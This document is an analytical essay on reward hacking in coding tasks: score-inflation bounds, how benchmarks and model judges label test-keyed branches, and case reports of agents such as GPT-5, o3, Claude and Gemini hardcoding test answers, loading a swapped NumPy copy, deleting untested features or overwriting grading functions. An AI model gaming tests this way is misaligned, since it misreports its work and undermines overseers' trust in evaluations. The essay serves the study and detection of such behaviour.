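| Feedback | Bits | Error radius with 3 configurations | Configurations needed for a radius of $0.1B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, one finished program | 0 | $0.71B$ | 150 |
| One bit per round | 10 | $1.33B$ | 530 |
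| Three 64-bit numbers per round | 1,920 | $14.9B$ | 67,000 |

A radius of $1.33B$ is useless, because no score can be wrong by more than the whole range. The table also shows that much of the problem is having only three configurations, which would be too few even without a search. Ten bits of feedback multiply the number of configurations needed by about 3.5, and full numerical feedback multiplies it by more than 400.

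With a larger pool, the same kind of bound becomes useful. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let AI agents submit up to 50 machine-learning models and told them only whether each one beat the best so far. With 5,000 validation examples, the bound on the error was 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 after the seventh improvement. The agents did at least as well with this one-bit feedback as with full scores.

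The bound is also a worst case, so a search that receives thousands of bits may still produce an accurate score. Bertran and colleagues note that models have overfitted surprisingly little to heavily reused machine-learning benchmarks. A small radius limits the error in an average, but it doesn't show that a program is correct, because a program with an excellent average can still be wrong on a rare configuration.

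### A branching program that reaches the bound

Gallego constructs a program that inflates its score at the same rate as the upper bound, which proves that the bound has the right form. The construction assumes that a program can sort configurations into $m$ equally likely groups and score $\sigma$ above or below some base score in whichever groups its author chooses. It also requires the pool to contain at least four configurations per group on average.

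1. The search puts the groups in pairs.
2. For each pair, it submits a program that is fast on one group and slow on the other, and asks whether this scores at least as well as a plain program. The one-bit answer reveals which group is more common in the pool.
3. The final program is fast on the more common group in every pair and slow on the other.

If the pool has six configurations from one group and three from its partner, for example, that pair raises the measured total by $3\sigma$. On new configurations the two groups are equally likely, so the gains and losses cancel and the true score stays exactly at the base. The measured score exceeds it on average by at least

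$$\frac{\sigma}{8}\sqrt{\frac{m}{N}}.$$

The search uses $k = m/2$ bits, so the inflation grows with $\sqrt{k/N}$, as the upper bound does when $k$ is large. With 48 configurations in 12 groups, six one-bit answers guarantee an average inflation of about 3 points on a 100-point scale. In Gallego's simulation, the average inflation was 14 points.

Every program in this construction can be correct on every input, because the branches need to differ only in speed. The programs can also pass the removal check, so a correct general path doesn't prevent an inflated score. The kernel with a fast branch for $d = 2$ is a practical example. The search that produced it was easier to exploit than the theoretical one. It used three fixed configurations, so a kernel could be fast on all three, and the model received full results instead of single bits.

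### Configurations that are hard to guess

A branch that names a configuration is useful only if that configuration comes up. Suppose each program names at most $L$ configurations, treats all others alike, and shifts its score by at most $\sigma$ on the ones it names. If no configuration has a probability above $\mu$, the average inflation is at most

$$2\sigma L\sqrt{\frac{\mu}{N}}.$$

Gallego compares two ways to choose held-out tests for a cryptographic transform. Few standard prime moduli exist, so a program can have a branch for each. If the evaluator instead draws the transform's size from about 100,000 values, $\mu$ is around 0.00001, and the bound is $0.018\sigma$ for $N = 2{,}048$ and $L = 128$. The branching construction guarantees $0.031\sigma$ when the program can recognize 128 equally likely groups, and it reached about $0.14\sigma$ in simulation.

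This protection doesn't extend to guards that test a range. A program can divide 100,000 sizes into a few equally likely ranges and treat each range differently, without naming any size. In a simulation with 25,600 equally likely values, ranges inflated the score about 47 times as much as named values did. A sorting library's size cutoff is also a range guard, so banning range guards would also ban ordinary engineering.

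Other failures, such as those of Gemini's bucket kernel and Opus 4.7's multiplication routine, can occur without any check of the configuration. The upper bound still applies to them because it holds for any program, but the result about hard-to-guess configurations does not.

None of these formulas depends on intent, so the upper bound is the same for a model trying to fool the grader and for one trying to write the best kernel it can. A benchmark's designers can therefore limit feedback or enlarge the pool without judging anyone's motives. But the bound doesn't help a grader decide whether a particular branch was cheating.

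## Labelling studies: how benchmarks and model judges classify special-case branches

Researchers who want to count reward hacks have to label programs one at a time, whereas a benchmark can limit how far a search inflates its score without judging any single program. The researchers write a definition and have human reviewers or, more often, a language model apply it. Most of these definitions cover programs that fake a solution. A program that stores a test's answer but also solves the whole problem is harder to label, and graders' rules conflict on how to classify it.

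### Six rules applied to program C

Program C returns 168 for $n = 1000$ and otherwise counts primes with a correct sieve. Gabor and colleagues' definition of hardcoding in *EvilGenie* doesn't settle whether this is a hack, because it leaves open whether general code must also handle the tested inputs or only has to exist somewhere in the program.

The prompt they give their model judges leans toward the second interpretation. It counts stored outputs as true hacking when the program returns them "without solving the general problem", but program C does solve the general problem. The prompt lists detecting test patterns and returning precomputed answers under heuristics, with the note that this "may be valid optimization".

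The auditing prompt in *TestJack* defines special-casing as branches on the tests' inputs with a "generic-but-wrong fallback", which excludes program C. A separate check compares numbers and text in the code with those in the tests, and would flag the 168. But auditors can rate a finding as serious only if they can write a test that demonstrates the fault. Program C is correct, so no test can make it give a wrong answer, and it would get a note at most.

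*The Verification Horizon* (2026), which classifies hacks in software tasks, has a category called visible-test overfitting. This category includes any branch on sample inputs or expected text, whatever the rest of the program does.

| Grader | What decides the label | Program C |
|---|---|---|
| Gabor and colleagues, definition | Whether the code handles tested inputs generally | Unclear |
| Gabor and colleagues, judge prompt | Whether the program solves the general problem | Probably a heuristic |
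| *TestJack* | Whether a new test exposes a fault | A note at most |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Whether the code copies values from visible tests | Hack |
| Meek and colleagues | Whether the code detects test inputs and returns stored outputs | Hack |
| *The Verification Horizon* | Whether the code branches on sample inputs | Hack |

All six rules flag program D, whose general path is wrong. They disagree about program C because some concern the program's method and others its results. The judge that Meek and colleagues use flags stored answers and exempts ordinary implementations, whether or not they are correct.

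The same conflict arises over real programs. The tests for one *EvilGenie* problem required an exact number of decimal places, which varied arbitrarily from answer to answer. Claude's program calculated the result properly, but if the result was close to one of eight values from the tests, it printed that value with the expected digits. GPT-5, acting as judge, labelled this a hack. The human reviewers overruled it because the stored values affected only the formatting. The monitor that Khalifa and colleagues use would presumably flag the program too, since its rule covers any value copied from a visible test.

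### Programs that are partly general

*EvilGenie* consists of 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks. The agent can read or edit everything in its working folder, which contains the problem, a solution file, the visible tests and the script that runs them. Nine problems are ambiguous because their tests contain an error or accept only one of several right answers. For one input, any pair $(A, 1)$ with a positive whole number $A$ is correct, but the test accepts only $(20250126, 1)$, which an honest solver has almost no chance of guessing.

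Gabor and colleagues ran three commercial coding agents: Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Five model judges, the held-out tests and a check for edited test files flagged suspicious submissions, and a person made the final decision.

| Label | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded tests, 145 unambiguous problems | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
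| Heuristic, 145 unambiguous problems | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Hardcoded tests, 9 ambiguous problems | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% |
| Heuristic, 9 ambiguous problems | 11.1% | 22.2% | 0% |

A heuristic solution has some real structure but doesn't solve the problem in general. One of Claude's programs searched exhaustively on small inputs and returned 0 for all large ones, so its guarded special path was sound but its general fallback was fake. Gabor and colleagues call such programs misaligned but not reward hacks, since they may be an honest best effort. Three of Claude's heuristic solutions passed all the tests, including the held-out ones, because the tests covered the possible inputs poorly.

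After hardcoding answers, Claude often went on to attempt a real solution. In all three cases where it hardcoded answers to an unambiguous problem, it stored only a few of them, and at least two of those programs failed the visible tests. A study that looks for hacks only among passing programs would miss hardcoding in programs that fail. Khalifa and colleagues restrict their rate to passing programs because, they argue, a program that fails the visible tests hasn't exploited anything. Including and excluding failing programs are both reasonable choices, but the resulting rates aren't directly comparable.

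Whether heuristics count as reward hacks affects the measured rate even more. GPT-5 labelled 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs as strict reward hacks, and 25.3% when heuristics were included. Anthropic's classifier flagged 14% of the same model's runs on Anthropic's own set of tasks. Gabor and colleagues couldn't tell from Anthropic's system cards for Claude 4 and 4.5 whether that figure includes heuristics. They note that Anthropic published very few details about the classifier and no data on its accuracy.

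*TestJack* describes another partly general program, written for the book catalog Open Library. The task was to move readers' notes from one book record to another without losing any that conflict with existing notes, and to report how many failed to move. The benchmark's test contained one note, which conflicted. GPT-5.6's patch reported exactly one failure however many notes conflicted, and it canceled the whole move instead of transferring the other notes. New tests with two conflicts, or with one conflict and one movable note, exposed both faults.

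*TestJack* presents this as reward hacking but makes no claim about the model's intent. Because the task description mentioned "one failure", the paper doesn't treat the constant 1 by itself as proof of gaming and relies on the wrong behavior instead. In its headline result, 1,545 of 4,487 passing programs (34.4%) violated a requirement. This isn't a hacking rate, because it includes ordinary oversights.

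### How many hacks judges catch

Gabor and colleagues compared seven models as judges on 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code, 12 of which were hacks. Three of the models, including GPT-5, missed no hacks on unambiguous problems, but those problems accounted for only about four of the hacks. This is weak evidence of reliability, because a judge that misses half of all hacks would still catch all four one time in 16.

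On ambiguous problems, GPT-5 missed two hacks and raised two false alarms. Both misses involved a problem that asked for positive integers but had a wrong test, which expected 3 and 0 for the input 27. The agent had added special logic to satisfy the test, and the reviewers counted this as a hack because it prioritized the tests over the problem. GPT-5 hadn't seen the tests, so the special logic may have looked like an honest mistake.

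The finished code alone may not show where a stored answer came from. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) distinguishes between an agent that opens the test file and copies its answers and one that copies a worked example in the problem statement. Both can produce identical code, and the paper's judge receives the problem and the final code but not the record of which files the agent opened.

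In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested judges on longer records of an agent working with a user. Their benchmark, TRACE, has 517 records, 249 of them free of hacks. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the records using a list of 54 kinds of hack, and three engineers reviewed them and rejected about a fifth. The best judge, GPT-5.2, had a "detection rate" of 45% when it judged one record at a time and 63% when it could compare several.

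Deshpande and colleagues describe the second figure as detecting 63% of the hacks, but it is a macro F1 score. For each label, hack or honest, let precision $p$ be the share of the judge's uses of that label that are right, and recall $r$ the share of records with that true label that the judge finds. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p + r},$$

and the macro score is the average over the two labels. On the full set of 517 records, a judge that never raised a false alarm but found only one hack in eight would score about 45%. Tossing a coin would score about 50%. A judge with no false alarms would need to find only about 35% of the hacks to score 63%. Claude Opus 4.5 was a judge of this cautious type when it saw one record at a time, with perfect precision and very poor recall.

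Judges often excused a hack because the user in the record had accepted the result or because the agent had admitted the shortcut. They were best at naming hacks that modify tests or target particular test inputs. TRACE's list of hacks that target particular inputs includes lookup tables for visible test inputs and chains of conditions that match those inputs exactly. The list has no exception for a program with a correct general path.

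### GSO's detector

GSO asks models to speed up existing software libraries, so a patch can preserve every tested answer and still be a change that the organizers don't want to reward. Shetty and Jain (2025) describe HackDetector, which works as follows:

1. A patch passes the correctness and speed tests.
2. The detector assembles the relevant tests, the human expert's patch, the model's patch, and a short rubric for distinguishing improvement from gaming.
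3. GPT-5 reads this material $K$ times independently and gives a verdict with reasons each time.
4. The majority verdict becomes the label. If $v$ of the $K$ verdicts agree with the majority, the stated confidence is $v/K$.

Voting reduces random errors. If each verdict is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of five is right about 99% of the time. But if the rubric leads GPT-5 to make the same mistake every time, the detector reports that mistake with 100% confidence. Shetty and Jain tuned the system by checking hundreds of detected hacks by hand, which exposes false alarms but not hacks the detector missed.

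The leaderboard's organizers report that 30% of attempts were hacks on average, and that 18% were hacks that passed the correctness tests. Requiring at least 95% of the expert's speedup removed most of these and left 1% to 5%. When the organizers adjusted the leaderboard for hacks, OpenAI's o3 fell from second place to sixth.

Some verdicts are easy to accept. To speed up the numerical library NumPy, o3 added a startup file that made Python load a different copy of NumPy, so the benchmark never measured the code that o3 was supposed to improve. Gemini made the data library Pydantic faster by deleting code that lets programs save certain objects, a feature the tests didn't cover. Other verdicts depend on a contested rule. GSO penalizes memoization, but the judge that Meek and colleagues use exempts it if the outputs don't change.

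### The half-precision table

GPT-5's patch to NumPy's exponential function, `np.exp`, is a harder case. It relies on a table of all 65,536 half-precision (16-bit) values, including infinities and the codes for undefined results. The patch replaced `np.exp` with a Python function that does the following:

1. If the caller has set an option, such as where to write the output, it calls the original function.
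2. Otherwise it converts the input to an array. If the numbers aren't half-precision, it calls the original function.
3. On the first half-precision call, it fills a table. It converts all 65,536 values to single precision (32 bits), applies the original function, and rounds the results back to half precision.
4. It reads each input's 16 bits as a whole number and returns the table entry at that position.

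The number 1 has the bit pattern for 15,360, for example, so entry 15,360 holds 2.71875, the half-precision number closest to $e$.

GSO's organizers called the patch "classic reward gaming", objecting that it speeds up only the half-precision default call that some tests make and discards the function's other normal behavior.

The first objection is weak. Almost anyone with half-precision numbers would use the default call, and the expert's patch also targets half precision. The table covers every half-precision number, including those no test contains. Its answers should also match the old ones. According to *Should we revert float16 loops (and what are the precision requirements)?*, a discussion among NumPy developers, the library's half-precision functions used to calculate in single precision, and GPT-5 filled the table the same way. The guard is therefore sound on ordinary arrays, and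 the general path is NumPy's own code.

The second objection is partly right. Calls with options still reach the original function, but the patch replaces `np.exp`, a ufunc (NumPy's standard kind of function object), with a plain Python function. For every number type, this removes ufunc methods such as `np.exp.at`, which applies the exponential to chosen positions in an array. The formula for $P$ can't represent this loss because it covers only what a program returns for an input.

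The printed code has other faults that GSO's organizers don't mention:

- NumPy's masked arrays mark some entries as invalid. The conversion in step 2 drops those marks, so a half-precision masked array comes back as a plain one.
- $e^{12}$ is about 162,755, which is too large for half precision. NumPy normally returns infinity with a warning, but the table returns infinity silently. Filling the table triggers an overflow warning on the first call, even if the caller's own input was harmless.
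- If the input is a Python list of ordinary numbers, the new function converts it to an array to check its type, and the original function then converts it again. Those users get a slower `np.exp`.
- Someone who needs only a few half-precision exponentials has to wait for the program to calculate 65,536 of them.

The patch fails the removal check because deleting it changes more than speed. The missing ufunc methods make it incorrect only if $S$ includes them. If more than half of the models with passing programs skip an unstated requirement, *TestJack* treats the task description as unclear and doesn't blame the program. For `np.exp`, the requirement seems obvious to anyone who maintains NumPy, since other software relies on these functions being ufuncs.

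The expert added half-precision kernels inside the existing ufunc and let NumPy choose among them according to the processor. This is also a guarded fast path, but it keeps the ufunc's methods and masked arrays working. Such kernels can lose accuracy. The NumPy developers were discussing whether to revert some native half-precision code because its error on certain hardware had risen from about 0.5 to more than 2 units in the last place. One unit is the gap between neighboring half-precision numbers, which is about 0.001 just above 1. A table inside the ufunc would have kept the methods and masked arrays working without this loss of accuracy.

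A NumPy maintainer would be right to reject GPT-5's patch, but calling it a reward hack seems wrong. It was a real speedup for a natural class of inputs, but it fit badly into the library. The label puts it in the same category as o3's swapped copy of NumPy, which improved nothing in the code under test.

### Where graders agree

Graders label clear cases fairly consistently, but their agreement weakens when a program mixes honest and suspicious code. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa,

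$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two graders agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance.

Khalifa and colleagues compared their monitor, GPT-5-nano, with human labels. On LeetCode problems, $\kappa$ ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across eight versions of the models. The lowest value came with 96% raw agreement, which is possible because hacks were rare. If two graders each flag about 5% of programs, they agree on 90% by chance alone. The results on HumanEval, an easier set of problems, are harder to trust. They include values of $\kappa$ up to 0.71 alongside 75% raw agreement, but $\kappa$ can't exceed about 0.53 when graders agree on 75% of yes-or-no labels.

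The printed examples are also easy to classify. One of the two hacks returns 1 for every input, under a comment that this makes the test pass. The other returns stored answers for the two lists in the tests and 0 for all other lists. The two programs labelled as ordinary overfitting are general algorithms with bugs. None of the four has stored answers in front of a working general path.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Its two model judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, with $\kappa = 0.872$, but $\kappa$ fell to 0.52 on one kind of task, where they had to decide how much apparent success was only noise. The study also includes human labels, mainly for difficult cases. The two judges agreed on 23 of the human-labelled runs, and their shared answer matched the human label on only 18 of those.

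Agreement between model judges is weak evidence that they are right. On TRACE, the three best judges agreed 90.9% of the time, although the best scored only 63%, so they must have made many of the same mistakes. When Deshpande and colleagues ran each judge three times, its verdicts on test-case targeting never changed, but its verdicts on runtime manipulation, which includes filling caches with expected results in advance, agreed only 57.1% of the time.

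Some of the disagreement is about where to draw the line. *Incident-Arena* (2026) found that judges agreed more on which runs were more suspicious than others than on how to categorize each run. Instructions can also affect where a judge draws the line. *FrogNano* (2026) uses simple rules to flag possible hacks, then tells its judge that most of the flagged runs are false positives. That warning probably makes the judge clear more borderline programs.

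None of these studies measures agreement on programs like C. The closest cases are two *EvilGenie* submissions that calculated the right answers and then stored the tests' decimal formats. GPT-5 labelled both as hacks, and the human reviewers disagreed both times.

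## Does a test-keyed branch beside a correct solution count as a reward hack?

Graders disagree about program C, the correct sieve with a stored answer for $n = 1000$, partly because they have different scores in mind. C is a reward hack if the score includes running time measured at $n = 1000$, but not if it only counts passed tests. There are objections to both claims.

### Why the branch looks harmless

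Program C's sieve would earn the full test score on its own, whereas program D gets its whole score from stored answers. Calling someone a cheat usually implies that they got something they hadn't earned, and program C's author got nothing extra if the score depends only on the tests.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, make this argument easier to check, because they give a formal definition. It compares the true reward with the proxy that the AI optimizes. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, and $J(\pi)$ is the average reward it earns. The two rewards are hackable if some pair of policies satisfies

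$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

In other words, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. In one of their examples, a person wants a robot to clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and values each room equally. If the proxy counts only the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic scores higher on the proxy than one that cleans the other two rooms, so the rewards are hackable. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such pair of policies exists. An increase in the proxy that leaves the true reward unchanged doesn't make the rewards hackable.

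To apply this to code, treat each program as a policy, and let the true reward be the share of right answers for $n$ below 10,000. If the proxy is the share of visible tests passed, program D makes the rewards hackable. A sieve that is wrong only at $n = 100$ passes two of the three tests and is right 99.99% of the time, while program D passes all three and is right 0.08% of the time. Switching from that sieve to program D therefore raises the proxy but lowers the true reward. Switching to program C can't lower the true reward, because program C already has the highest possible true reward.

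Now suppose the proxy is the speedup at $n = 1000$ for programs that pass the tests, and the true reward is the average speedup for people who ask about many different values of $n$. Say the plain sieve takes 20 microseconds at $n = 1000$ and program C takes 0.02. Program E is a new sieve that is twice as fast as the plain one for every $n$.

| Program | Speedup at $n = 1000$ | Average speedup for users |
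|---|---|---|
| Plain sieve | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1,000 | About 1 |
| E | 2 | 2 |

Program C beats E on the proxy by a factor of 500 but loses to it on the true reward, so program C makes these rewards hackable. If we compared C only with the plain sieve, the result would depend on the small amount of time needed to check the guard and on how often users call the function with $n = 1000$. If the check takes 0.01 microseconds, the branch saves users time overall when more than about one call in 2,000 has $n = 1000$, and wastes a tiny amount of time otherwise.

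The definition is limited here because it classifies pairs of rewards, with a program only as an example, and because it is very strict. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies may choose at random with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only when they rank all policies identically or when one of them gives every policy the same value. Almost any realistic test score is therefore hackable. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a summary for a wider audience, acknowledges that this notion is fairly strong and that weaker ones may be enough in practice.

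*A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk published by FAR.AI, raises the related problem of how badly a policy must perform to count as hacking. It proposes comparing the policy with a reference policy, which represents the behavior the designer had in mind when choosing the reward. If the reference is an ordinary prime counter, program C does about as well on correctness and on users' speed, so it is hard to say that program C performs poorly. The comparison misses the problem with the timed score, which is that program C takes the place of program E.

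### Later errors that the tests would miss

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists "special-casing test inputs" as a hack and, like several of the graders' rules, makes no exception for programs that also contain a correct general solution. One reason not to make an exception is that when a program returns a stored answer for a test input, the test doesn't check the general code.

Suppose a maintainer later speeds up program C's sieve by crossing out only the multiples of primes up to 19. This works for every $n$ up to 529. At $n = 1000$ the new sieve would return 177, because it counts nine composite numbers as primes, beginning with $529 = 23 \times 23$. The tests at 10 and 100 still pass. The test at 1000 would have caught the error, but the branch returns 168 without running the sieve, so that test passes too and the maintainer releases a broken program.

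This is a real drawback, but every fast path has some version of it. Program A's simple loop also keeps the test at $n = 10$ away from its sieve, and no array of fewer than 24 elements tests the quicksort in libc++. A switch that sends all tests to the general path solves the problem in each case. Program C is worse in one respect, because a test that reaches its branch only compares 168 with 168, while a test that reaches program A's loop still checks code that could be wrong for other small values of $n$. The branch wastes a test without benefiting the maintainer, which is a good reason to delete it in a code review but does not show that the original score was too high.

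### What the grader can no longer infer

A grader runs three tests to learn about thousands of other inputs. Suppose half of all submitted sieves are correct, and each test independently exposes half of the faulty ones. If a program with no stored answers passes all three tests, the probability that its sieve is correct rises from 1/2 to

$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + (1/2)(1/2)^3} = \frac{8}{9} \approx 89\%.$$

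If the program stores one of the answers, that test passes whether or not the sieve works, so the probability that the sieve works is only 80%. If it stores all three, the tests provide no evidence and the probability stays at 50%. These figures hold even when the sieve is correct, so the grader who gives program C full marks is right but has weaker evidence than they think.

NIST gives two reasons why evaluators should care about unintended solutions. The results may not carry over outside the evaluation, and the comparison may be unfair to models that follow the intent of the instructions. The first reason applies to program C whether or not speed counts. The second applies only when speed counts, because a plain sieve also gets full marks on the tests.

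The loss of evidence is a flaw in the measurement, which the grader can fix by reading the code, adding tests or running the sieve alone. None of these fixes would lower program C's test score.

### What training might reinforce

A trainer has more to worry about than a grader, because training affects a model's habits as well as single programs. Suppose a model writes a correct sieve in 60% of its attempts, and every faulty one fails a visible test, so it passes 60% of the time without stored answers. If it always stores all three answers, it passes every time, but still only 60% of its programs are correct. Most of those programs are harmless, but the habit also gets the model rewarded for the 40% that are wrong.

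Skalse's definition applies directly to this comparison because a policy can cover many attempts. A second model that stores nothing and writes a correct sieve 70% of the time would earn less reward than the first (70% against 100%), even though it deserves more. So the argument that program C, judged as a single program, is not a reward hack doesn't extend to the policy that produced it. The experiments address a closely related question but don't establish whether training on harmless branches would strengthen such a policy.

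Learned hacking spreads to new coding tasks. Khalifa and colleagues trained models on their arithmetic task, where the models learned to tamper with the checking script or the problem itself, and then tested them on HumanEval. The share of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's passing programs that the monitor flagged rose from 4% to 41%. The model now hacked differently, by copying answers from visible tests. Because the monitor flags any copied value, a few of the flagged programs may also have had working general code, but the researchers don't count them separately.

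Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b in coding environments that it could hack. Its hacking rate on held-out problems rose from 3% to 38%. Versions that had first learned a written set of principles, including a rule against gaming evaluations, also learned to hack. The held-out tests contradicted the task, so a program could pass them only by getting part of the task wrong, and no branch added to pass them could be harmless.

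Evidence is mixed on whether models that learn to reward hack also misbehave more widely. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) gave 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests to Llama 3.3 70B. The available hacks included matching test inputs and returning the expected outputs. Models that learned to hack also behaved worse in unrelated scenarios, such as one where an AI can frame a colleague for breaking financial rules, but not when the training prompt described hacking as acceptable. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a version of o3-mini became more deceptive about its tools as it learned to hack unit tests, while a baseline became less so. But Golechha, Black and Bloom got inconsistent results when they tried to reproduce such effects with open models in *Some Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*. In *Reward Hacking Without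 Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov found that hacking spread to quite different coding environments without severe misalignment.

*Supervised Finetuning on Low Harm Reward Hacking Generalises* found that models trained on hacks that did only minor harm hacked much more often on tasks where the harm was serious. The training examples were still hacks that did some harm, though, and program C's branch doesn't make any answer worse.

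Two results come closer to harmless special-casing. The first is that models sometimes cheat when they don't need to. A small Qwen model that could overwrite its grading function learned to do so in about 93% of its answers. About 14% of all its answers were correct but overwrote the function anyway, and in some runs wrong answers later replaced these.

The other comes from *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. It has an unusual design:

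1. Each problem had one wrong test, and the prompt urged GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them. It did so 28% of the time.
2. The researchers kept only programs with no special-casing, and checked them with a model judge and by hand.
3. They trained the model on these programs and the reasoning that led to them, but without the prompt that encouraged hacking.
4. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model special-cased more often than before.

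The likely explanation is the reasoning, half of which mentioned the tests. Correct code can apparently teach a bad habit if the reasoning that produced it mentions the tests, but the researchers didn't train on the code alone. GPT-4.1, which already special-cased often, did so less after the same training, but the drop was smaller than when the researchers left the prompt in.

None of these experiments rewarded test-keyed branches in front of working general code and then measured what the model learned. One way to test this would be to train two copies of a model on the same correct programs, adding stored test answers to the programs for the first copy only, and compare how often each copy later hardcodes an answer it can't compute. I expect the first copy would hardcode more often, since the habit spreads so readily elsewhere, but Jose and Stastny's result with the permissive prompt suggests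 that the outcome may depend on whether the model regards the branch as cheating.

### The verdict on program C

Program C is not a reward hack if the score counts passed tests, since a hack has to raise the score and this branch doesn't. The branch is still bad code because it hides later errors and weakens the evidence from the tests. A trainer who worries that the model will make a habit of writing such branches can reasonably penalize them, as long as nobody reports the number of penalized programs as the number of hacks.

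If the score includes the time at $n = 1000$, program C is a reward hack even though all its answers are right. The score should reflect how fast the program counts primes, and the branch raises it a thousandfold without counting any. But if the score is meant for one fixed job, such as serving a single user who always asks how many primes are below 1000, storing the answer is an excellent optimization.

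The code, including its correct general path, is identical in all these cases, so a criterion based only on that path can't distinguish them.

### Where the criterion admits too much and too little

The criterion wrongly admits, for example, Program C under a timed score. It also admits kernels tuned only where a search measured them, since Gallego's neglected general branches were slow but correct.

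The removal reading also rejects innocent code. A recursive Fibonacci function needs a branch for $n < 2$, and without it the function calls itself forever. One of the programs that *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* classes as innocent adds up $n$ terms of a geometric progression, with first term $a$ and ratio $r$:

$$\text{sum} = \begin{cases} an & \text{if } r = 1 \\ a\,\dfrac{1 - r^n}{1 - r} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

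For $a = 5$, $n = 4$ and $r = 1$, the answer is 20, but without the branch the program divides by zero. The branch runs for only one value of $r$, just as program C's runs for only one value of $n$. The removal check fails this branch, even though the program needs it, and passes program C's, which is unnecessary.

If we exempt the branch for $r = 1$ from the removal check because it belongs to the general path, program D's author could claim the same exemption for the three stored answers. The whole-program reading already rules out program D, because the program as a whole is wrong. The removal check is a poor test of honesty, though it is still useful to engineers who expect to change a guard, as in a just-in-time compiler.

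Some programs need no separate general path. Another innocent program from the same collection decides whether a month has exactly 28 days by checking only whether its number is 2, which gives the right answer for all 12 valid inputs. A KernelBench kernel written for the stated shape doesn't need a general path either. A grader who wants a larger domain $D$ should state it before the author starts work.

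### Three possible additions

One addition would require the guard to check a property that matters to the computation. A sorted array needs less work, and $r = 1$ breaks a formula, but 1000 has no property that makes counting primes easier. This rule accepts sorting cutoffs and rejects program C and guards that recognize tests by their hashes. But it also accepts the sumcheck kernel with a fast branch for $d = 2$, because the number of lists matters to the computation, even though that kernel's measured speedup was misleading.

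A second addition would require the gain to extend to a class of inputs, much as SPEC requires a gain outside its benchmarks. Program C would fail this rule, and GPT-5's half-precision table would pass because it covers every 16-bit number. But suppose a school's website shows the number of primes below 1000 on its front page and calls the function on every visit. Program C's branch would help every visitor, yet the rule would forbid it because it covers only one input. Counting the share of real calls that benefit would fix that case, but benchmark designers often don't know what the real calls are.

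The third addition is disclosure. If program C's author explains the branch, a grader can switch it off and rerun the tests, and a maintainer knows not to trust the result at $n = 1000$. Disclosure restores most of the lost evidence, but it doesn't change an automatic score, because a timing script ignores comments and still records a thousandfold speedup. Human or model judges may also be too forgiving, as the judges in Deshpande and colleagues' study were when an agent admitted its shortcut.

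Combining the additions doesn't remove these errors. A grader who required all three would forbid the school's useful branch, and a grader who accepted any one of them would admit program C to a speed leaderboard once its author added a comment.
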